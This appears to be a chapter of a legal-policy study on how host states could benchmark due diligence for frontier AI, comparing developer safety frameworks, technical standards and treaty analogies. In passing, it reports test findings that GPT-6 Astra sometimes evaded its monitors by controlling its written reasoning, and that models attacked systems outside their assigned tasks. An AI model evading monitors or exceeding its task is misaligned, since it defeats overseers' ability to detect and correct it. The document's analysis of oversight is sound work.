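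Some promises are precise enough to check. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It could identify them only because the policy had specified an interval and a margin. It then lengthened the interval to six months, to avoid rushed tests, and made the policy more flexible.

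American state laws strengthen this use of frameworks by penalising a large developer that does not follow the one it publishes. But the enforceable document may not be the best-known one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and EU law. It noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A regulator might therefore be able to enforce the narrower text while the public and foreign governments rely on the broader one. A host state that wanted to hold a developer to its commitments would have to specify which document counts.

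### Anthropic's rewrite and the clauses about competitors

The strongest objection to using a framework as the benchmark is that the developer who wrote it can weaken it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) restated the company's public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI describes the original commitment as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

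Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally. It also replaced some binding targets with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Anthropic promises to report progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

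Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. The second was that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. The third was that future models might need some safeguards that one company could not provide alone. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for a model's files as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

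Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a reasonable argument for a company, which cannot stop its competitors, but a poor one for a host state, which can impose the same rule on every developer under its jurisdiction. The state has a harder choice when the competitors are abroad, but its duty of prevention concerns activities in its own territory, and nothing in *Pulp Mills* suspends that duty because another state neglects its own.

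An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary. In the more likely situation, where rivals are close and their safeguards are doubtful, neither commitment requires a delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

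Since at least April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match the rival, but they still tie OpenAI's safeguards to the rival's, so the clause sets no minimum of its own.

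If a state made such frameworks its benchmark, one developer's carelessness could lower the standard for the next. The required safeguards could weaken even if the model remained just as dangerous to people abroad. A BAT document instead raises the standard, because the performance of good plants shows what regulators can reasonably demand of the others.

Frameworks can become stronger as well as weaker. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and some changes added checks, such as the Trust's power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others moved the thresholds. In May the company revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and in July it revised the one for automated research again. Under the July text, AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep its overall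 pace level. Anthropic explains these changes in a public log, but it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A foreign government could not be sure that the text it read in May still applied in July.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is the best available test of a framework under pressure, because the company had to apply its highest threshold to a model it wanted to sell. OpenAI was already dealing with the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. The table compares the company's reported actions with the relevant parts of its April 2025 framework.

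| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported doing | What the framework provided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Additional safeguards during development for models that have reached or are forecast to reach Critical |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a continuing hold on its largest planned run; some Astra work went on | A halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
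| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety requirements | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The same standard before release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions restricted | Publication of results, reasoning and safeguards |

Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the duty to halt began. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It stopped only the internal work that did not yet meet its stricter controls. If the duty applied from that day, work on Astra could continue only if those controls already amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI did not present them as one.

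OpenAI could answer that the duty begins when a model reaches Critical, and that it did not conclude the model had done so until 1 September. For a model that may reach that level, the framework requires only additional safeguards, and OpenAI had added them. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had also specified that Critical safeguards must stop malicious users from developing such attacks and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. On this reading the company complied. The framework's wording supports this reading slightly better than the stricter one, but this reading rewards a developer for taking longer to reach a firm conclusion about danger.

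In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that the framework would "evolve", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra by the existing threshold. The expectation was not a promise, but the missing update should have explained to outsiders what a Critical safeguard is.

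OpenAI delayed frontier research, isolated its training systems from the internet and one another, and required monitoring whenever Astra was used with software tools. It estimated that the monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards on release might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that did not take its framework seriously would probably not have accepted these burdens, although the Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI strong reasons to act.

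It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, because the framework sets no acceptable failure rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, made this complaint about the 2025 text and concluded that it was not much of a commitment. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests where users tried to get round its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore still got past the model's own refusals, although other filters might then have stopped it.

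OpenAI's tests of the model's own conduct also gave different results from the government's. OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. In the simulations described earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as Sol. The two tests used different situations, so both results may be accurate. But an assessment based only on the developer's choice of test would have shown only an improvement.

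OpenAI disclosed other weaknesses on the day of release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra generally respected restrictions better. Still, monitoring was one of the main safeguards behind the finding of acceptable risk, and the framework let OpenAI decide how much this weakness mattered.

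Two months later the company had tightened its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before each stage of development, frontier training without live internet access, and a decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers can raise their standards quickly as well as lower them. This flexibility is useful to a company, but it means a judge may find that the framework in force at the time of an assessment described less than the company already knew it should do.

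### How the frameworks fare on the four tests

Every framework fails the test of outside authorship, because the operator writes it. Consulting experts does not change this while the company has the last word on the text. Whether frameworks pass the test of acceptance is less clear. No foreign government has agreed to be bound by a Californian company's policy, but a host state may accept one indirectly by passing a law that requires developers to follow their frameworks. That law would let a claimant cite the framework against the host state, but the host state could not cite it against the claimant, who never accepted it.

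The frameworks are specific in some places and vague in others. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes abilities that testers can try to demonstrate, as they did when Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. The safeguards are much vaguer, because "sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument" cannot be measured. The most exact commitments often appear outside the frameworks. For example, OpenAI's blog post of 18 August set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces suspicious activity. An auditor could use that kind of figure, but the framework contains nothing like it.

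Frameworks are weakest on data. Even outsiders who test a model cannot normally see the monitoring records, the results of abandoned tests or the discussion that led to a finding. Anthropic's outside reviewers would see an almost complete Risk Report, but only when the policy or the Trust calls for a review. Its yearly third-party check covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. On these four tests, a framework falls well short of the BAT document.

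### A floor, evidence and a defence

Using a framework as a minimum standard requires much less of it. If a developer falls below its own published standard and the host state does nothing, the state has tolerated conduct that even the developer considered too risky, which is strong evidence of poor supervision. A company's own limit can become a legitimate standard if the state adopts it, as Uruguay did with the limit on chlorinated compounds from the mill's assessment.

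A developer's framework can serve as a minimum standard only if the developer cannot weaken it. A state could hold the developer to the version in force when it gave notice of a training run, and allow later changes for that model only if they strengthened protection. It could refuse to recognise clauses that relax safeguards because of a competitor. It would also need to set its own minimum for dangers that a framework omits, such as cyberattacks in Anthropic's case. Otherwise, the developer that promised the least would be the least exposed to enforcement.

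Frameworks and the reports made under them are better evidence of feasibility. If one company can isolate its training systems, monitor every use of a dangerous model and still sell it, a competitor of similar size will struggle to argue that such measures are impracticable. Anthropic's policy applies similar reasoning. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, the company commits to making a significant effort to reach the same standard. A regulator could make this voluntary commitment a requirement for all large developers. However, this method would identify only the best existing practice, which the 2025 grades suggest may still be inadequate.

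A developer's framework is too weak to serve as a full defence, because the state has to reach its own conclusion about the harm to other countries. The International Court of Justice did not treat even good-faith compliance with the climate treaties as compliance with custom, so it is very unlikely to treat compliance with one company's policy that way. The state would also be citing a text that leaves out harms covered by customary law and was written by a company with an interest in the result.

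The developers claim less than this for their frameworks. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI has called on leading developers to set common safety standards and to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. If a host state offered either company's framework as a complete answer to a foreign claim, it would have to explain why it trusted the framework more than the company did.

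## Could technical standards or official codes serve as the benchmark?

No technical standard or official code available in late 2026 could by itself determine whether a host state had assessed a frontier model well enough. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest because it lists the most serious dangers, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted it. Both countries take part in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but its AI standards let each company choose its own limits. A claimant could still use these texts to show that an assessment had left out something a careful government would have examined.

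### Two ways a non-binding text can count

A treaty can give a non-binding text legal effect by referring to it. Article 41(a) of the river treaty did this for UNEP's guidelines, which Uruguay had to take into account. How much the text matters depends on the wording of the clause, because a duty to take a guideline into account, unlike a duty to conform to it, lets a state depart from the guideline after considering it.

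Without such a clause, a court can still use the text as evidence of due diligence, according to Foster's reading of the 2025 climate opinion. This route needs no new treaty, but judges weigh the text together with the state's capabilities, the available science and the precautionary approach. A claimant would have to take this route for frontier models, because no treaty obliges the main host states to follow an international body's advice on assessing them.

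### The WTO's presumption for food standards

The fullest example of the treaty route is the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which covers rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Countries use such rules to protect people, but can also use them to keep out foreign competitors. The agreement therefore ties the rules to international standards and names the bodies whose standards count. For food safety, it names the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run jointly.

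Suppose that Codex recommends a limit of 10 micrograms of a veterinary drug per kilogram of beef. Article 3 gives a country three options:

- It can adopt the whole standard. Its rule then conforms to the standard, and the agreement presumes that the rule is lawful.
- It can adopt part of the standard, for instance the limit but not the sampling method. Its rule is then "based on" the standard. It gets no presumption, but a country that complains still has to prove its case.
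- It can ban the drug altogether. It has a right to choose stricter protection, but a risk assessment must support the ban.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, explained these options in 1998, after the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. A lower panel had decided that "based on" meant "conform to". The Appellate Body disagreed, because that reading would have turned Codex's recommendations into binding rules, and it could not "lightly assume" that sovereign states had agreed to this. It also held that the presumption can be rebutted. The Europeans still lost, because they had no risk assessment that supported the ban.

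The agreement requires an evaluation of the "potential" for harm to health from food, which the Appellate Body distinguished from the probability of harm. A panel may not demand a minimum level of risk. It asks only whether the assessment sufficiently supports the measure, although a purely theoretical uncertainty is not enough. An assessment of a frontier model could likewise be adequate without a figure for the probability of a disaster.

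But the presumption works only because Codex standards are exact. An inspector can measure the drug residue in a piece of beef and compare it with the limit. No one could check a law this way against a standard that tells companies to manage AI risks appropriately.

The food agreement protects a country with strict rules against exporters who call them excessive, whereas a government worried about a foreign AI model would complain that the host state's rules were too weak. If an AI treaty copied the presumption that meeting the standard is enough, a host state could adopt a weak standard and use it as a defence against complaints from the countries at risk. A country that finds Codex too lax can stop meat at its border, but it cannot stop a pathogen made elsewhere with a model's help. An AI treaty would do better to presume a breach when a host state falls below the standard, and to leave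 open whether meeting it is enough.

Once a treaty gives standards legal force, states have more reason to fight over them. Codex adopted its limits for growth hormones in July 1995, six months after the food agreement took effect, by 33 votes to 29 with 7 abstentions. An AI treaty that named a standards body would probably move political disputes into that body's committees.

Other parts of the agreement would transfer more easily. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally on what it knows, as long as it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. A country that applies no international standard must explain its rules if an affected exporter asks. The agreement also directs panels to consult experts in scientific disputes, as the two joint dissenters in *Pulp Mills* recommended the Court do.

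### The seabed authority's list

The International Seabed Authority's *Recommendations for the guidance of contractors* (2023) are a better model for the content of an assessment. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission wrote them for contractors exploring for minerals on the deep seabed. Exploration regulations already require an impact assessment, and the recommendations explain how to carry one out. A contractor that finds a recommendation unworkable at its site can give its reasons, and the Authority can then exempt it.

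The recommendations list activities that need no assessment, such as taking small water samples, and activities that do, such as test-mining or dragging a sled across more than 10,000 square metres of a nodule field. For the second group, they list 17 items of information the contractor should provide, from the depth to which the machine cuts into the sediment to the spread of the cloud it raises. The contractor should also specify the events that would make it suspend or change the work. For test-mining, the contractor marks out a comparable zone that the machines will not disturb, so that scientists can tell the effects of mining from natural change.

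The contractor submits its statement at least a year ahead. The Commission reviews it for completeness, accuracy and statistical reliability, and the Authority publishes it with the Commission's recommendation and reasons. A contractor whose statement fails can revise and resubmit it.

An AI version could list the kinds of training runs that need a full assessment and prescribe tests for each danger. The undisturbed zone corresponds to a control group, such as people who attempt the same laboratory task without the model. The suspension events correspond to test results that would stop training.

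The Authority can enforce its process because nobody may explore the international seabed without a contract from it, but no international body controls access to AI chips or data centres. The Authority's timetable would not suit AI either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after first saying that it could not rule out the highest cyber threshold. If a developer had to give a year's notice, it would have to describe a model whose abilities it could only forecast.

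### Standards for managing AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, the main management standard for AI, in December 2023. A committee of national standards bodies wrote it. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the consequences of its systems for individuals, groups and societies, audits itself and corrects faults. Independent auditors can certify a company against the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

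The auditors check whether the company has a process and follows it. In the training run imagined earlier, the company's previous model had given people measurable help with steps in making a pathogen. The auditors would catch that company if it had made no assessment or kept no records, but probably not if it had recorded the danger and accepted it under its own criteria.

The American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published in January 2023. It groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A supplement on generative AI from July 2024 lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests actions for each. A company that used both documents could therefore miss the pathogen risk only by overlooking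 an explicit entry. But companies use the framework voluntarily, NIST does not certify them, and each user decides how much risk to tolerate.

Because NIST, an American agency, wrote the framework, a foreign government could cite it against the United States, much as the South China Sea arbitrators referred to China's own law. But a host state can easily rewrite a benchmark that its own agency maintains. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, though the list did not include weapons.

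In the European Union, a technical standard can have a legal effect much like that of a Codex limit. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that companies relying on it meet the requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

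CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a quality management system for any organisation that provides AI systems. The standard belongs to a wider set for high-risk uses, which under the Act include hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC also concerns high-risk systems, so following EN 18286 gives a developer no presumption that it has met Article 55, which governs the most capable general-purpose models. A developer could run an excellent quality system for a hiring tool without testing whether the underlying model helps people make pathogens.

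*prEN 18282*, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, gives January 2027 as its planned publication date. The standard would probably help more against model theft than against attacks that users carry out with a model.

### Guidance on what an assessment should contain

ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO (2025) published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems and their foreseeable applications may affect people and society. IEC (2025) describes it as suitable for organisations of any size. The contents list of ISO's final draft includes when to assess, who approves the result and how to monitor the system afterwards. Assessors are to document intended and unintended uses, the people affected, and the impact of failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

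That last heading is useful for a frontier model, because a developer using the template would have to write something about criminals. The draft also has a section on thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, but the organisation sets those thresholds itself. The document is guidance, so a company cannot be certified for following it. A claimant could cite it to show that misuse belongs in an assessment, but not to show which tests the developer should have run.

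In November 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, consultation with the people affected, the assessment and a plan to reduce the harm. Assessors consider how grave the harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. A pandemic would score very high on gravity, reach and irreversibility. But the method suits a system with a known purpose and setting, such as a tool that ranks welfare claims, better than a general model with millions of unknown users.

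HUDERIA accompanies the Council's 2024 treaty on AI, which requires its parties to assess and reduce risks. The treaty does not oblige them to use HUDERIA, so it contains no equivalent of Article 41(a). It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and a host state might place some frontier models in that category.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, approved its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in January 2026, drawing on a group of more than 100 experts from governments, companies, unions and civil society. "Due diligence" here means steps a company takes, not the standard by which courts judge states. The steps are to make responsible conduct part of company policies, identify harmful impacts, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on them and help remedy damage. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns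 against treating it as a "blueprint for compliance" with legal requirements.

The OECD guidance is most useful to a foreign government on consultation, which the Court found no duty to carry out in *Pulp Mills*. Under the guidance, companies should give people whom a system could harm truthful information and a chance to comment before major decisions. The OECD does not limit that group by country. National Contact Points, the government offices that promote the OECD's guidelines for companies, also handle alleged violations. They give people abroad a way to complain that the ISO standards lack, though the guidelines are voluntary.

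The guidance gives little detail on dangerous capabilities. It notes that people can turn AI systems to harmful uses that the designers never intended, but it takes what the OECD calls a "risk-agnostic" approach and leaves each company to identify its priorities. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), calls it the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk available. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had pressed for a stronger text, objects in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final version fails to identify many of the risks to people and the environment. The criticism is fair for a frontier model, since its developer could spend most of its effort on privacy and working conditions. However, the guidance also expects a company's effort to match the severity of the harm, so a developer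 that ignored known test results on pathogens would find its choice hard to defend.

### The EU's Code outside Europe

The Code of Practice would catch the most in the imagined training run, because the company would have to cover biological weapons and justify its conclusion to the AI Office. But the company would still set its own risk tiers and could finish the full assessment after training.

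The Code's European origin need not disqualify it elsewhere, since the BAT document in *Pulp Mills* was European too. A host state outside the EU could make the Code relevant by writing it into a law or permit, as Uruguay did with that document. The American state laws on frontier models do not do this, but they require developers to explain how they incorporate outside standards, and a developer could cite the Code in that explanation.

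Without such a step, a claimant could use the Code only as evidence. Several leading American developers have signed it, so the United States would struggle to argue that the Code's measures are impracticable. The United States could still deny that the Code is an international standard, since the EU prepared it to implement a statute about risks to the EU itself.

### Scores on the four tests

The four tests taken from the BAT document concern outside authorship, acceptance by both governments, specificity and outside checking.

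| Text | Outside authorship | Acceptance by the American and Chinese governments | Specific on dangerous capabilities | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, with industry members | Both countries take part in ISO; neither government requires it of developers | No | Certified auditors check the process |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes, with industry members | As for 42001 | Misuse only in general terms | None built in |
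| NIST framework | Yes | American text; no official role in China | Supplement names weapons but sets no limits | None built in |
| EN 18286 | Yes, with industry members | No | No | Limited; companies assess most high-risk systems themselves |
| OECD guidance | Yes | The United States is a member; China is not | No | Complaints to National Contact Points |
| HUDERIA | Yes | No | No | Depends on the state that uses it |
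| EU Code | Yes | No, though several American companies signed | Names four dangers; companies set the limits | AI Office and usually outside evaluators |

Judged by who wrote them, all seven texts are better benchmarks than a developer's own framework, but companies play a large part in writing technical standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the AI Act's standards. The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private and "market driven" activity. Seven of its officials observe the drafting committee's work. The Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard but cannot interfere in its technical content. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the drafters' affiliations.

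The complaint does not prove that companies weakened any particular standard. ANEC, a consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Industry also supplied information for the BAT document, but regulators could compare it with the discharges of working mills. Many of the people who know a frontier model's capabilities work for its developer, so a standards committee would need their help but would have few ways to check what they said.

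None of the seven texts contains anything like the limit of 6 milligrams per litre in the mill's permit. An equivalent for AI might limit how much a model may raise non-experts' success on a defined laboratory task, compared with a control group that has ordinary internet access. A committee would struggle to set that limit because nobody knows which increase in laboratory success makes a real attack significantly more likely. The lack of limits therefore reflects ignorance as well as commercial interest. But a standard could still specify the task, the size of the groups and the effort that testers must make, so that outsiders could compare different developers' results.

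Precise standards are hard to maintain because they are slow to revise. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee began work in June 2021 and took five years to produce its first standard for the EU AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the late standards as one reason why companies found compliance harder than expected.

CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on delayed drafts if the earlier comment stage went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments on those drafts would wait for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. Governments would have less reason to accept a standard whose drafters had put off answering objections.

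The OECD avoids the problem by keeping its text general, and plans an online tool to track new frameworks. The general text stays current but is too vague to measure a model against. A treaty could instead set a general duty and let a technical body update the tests every few months, with provisional limits where the evidence is poor. In any case, complying with an outdated standard is a weak defence, because new scientific knowledge can raise the level of care that due diligence requires.

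### Whether the United States and China would accept one

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China has favoured governing AI through the United Nations, and in July 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for co-operation on AI. But China's binding rules deal mainly with content, so it would be awkward for China to hold an American developer to a code that it did not apply to its own companies.

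A court can consider a text as evidence even if the host state has not accepted it, but judges will give less weight to one that the main host states have rejected. A state that refuses every common standard also takes a legal risk. Foster explains that, in the climate opinion, the Court held that states need not conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts towards appropriate collective action. That duty concerns the environment, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend both it and the duty of prevention to AI. If the court agreed, a government that had rejected the existing standards and proposed no alternative would have trouble showing good faith.

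### Which body could advise on AI

Article 41(a) referred to "international technical bodies" without defining them. The Court treated UNEP as one even though governments direct it, so a body did not have to be independent of governments to qualify. The food agreement is stricter about bodies it does not name. Their membership must be open to all WTO members, and a committee of those members must identify them.

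ISO would come close to meeting that condition, since it admits one standards body from each country. But neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor 42005 prescribes tests for dangerous capabilities. The OECD has relevant expertise but restricts its membership.

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year, but their reports must be "non-prescriptive" and may not cover military uses. The panel therefore cannot prescribe what an assessment must contain, but it can establish what a careful government should know, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did for the Court's climate opinion. If the panel reported that models could help untrained people make pathogens, a host state would struggle to claim that it did not know of the risk. The United States voted against the appointment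 of the panel's members in February 2026, but that vote would not make the panel's findings less relevant.

The network of AI safety institutes has the skills that the other bodies lack. Governments launched it in November 2024, with the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and South Korea among its first members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test models and have run joint exercises to compare their methods, so they could write a protocol for measuring how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. But the network is not based on a treaty, it cannot adopt binding standards, and China is not a member.

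A standards body's limited membership may matter less when both parties to a dispute belong to it. CARU, the river commission, had only two member states, and the Court still presumed that its water standards were adequate for a dispute between them. If Japan complained about an American model, a court would have similar reason to respect a protocol that both countries' institutes had helped to write. There would be no such protocol for a dispute between the United States and China.
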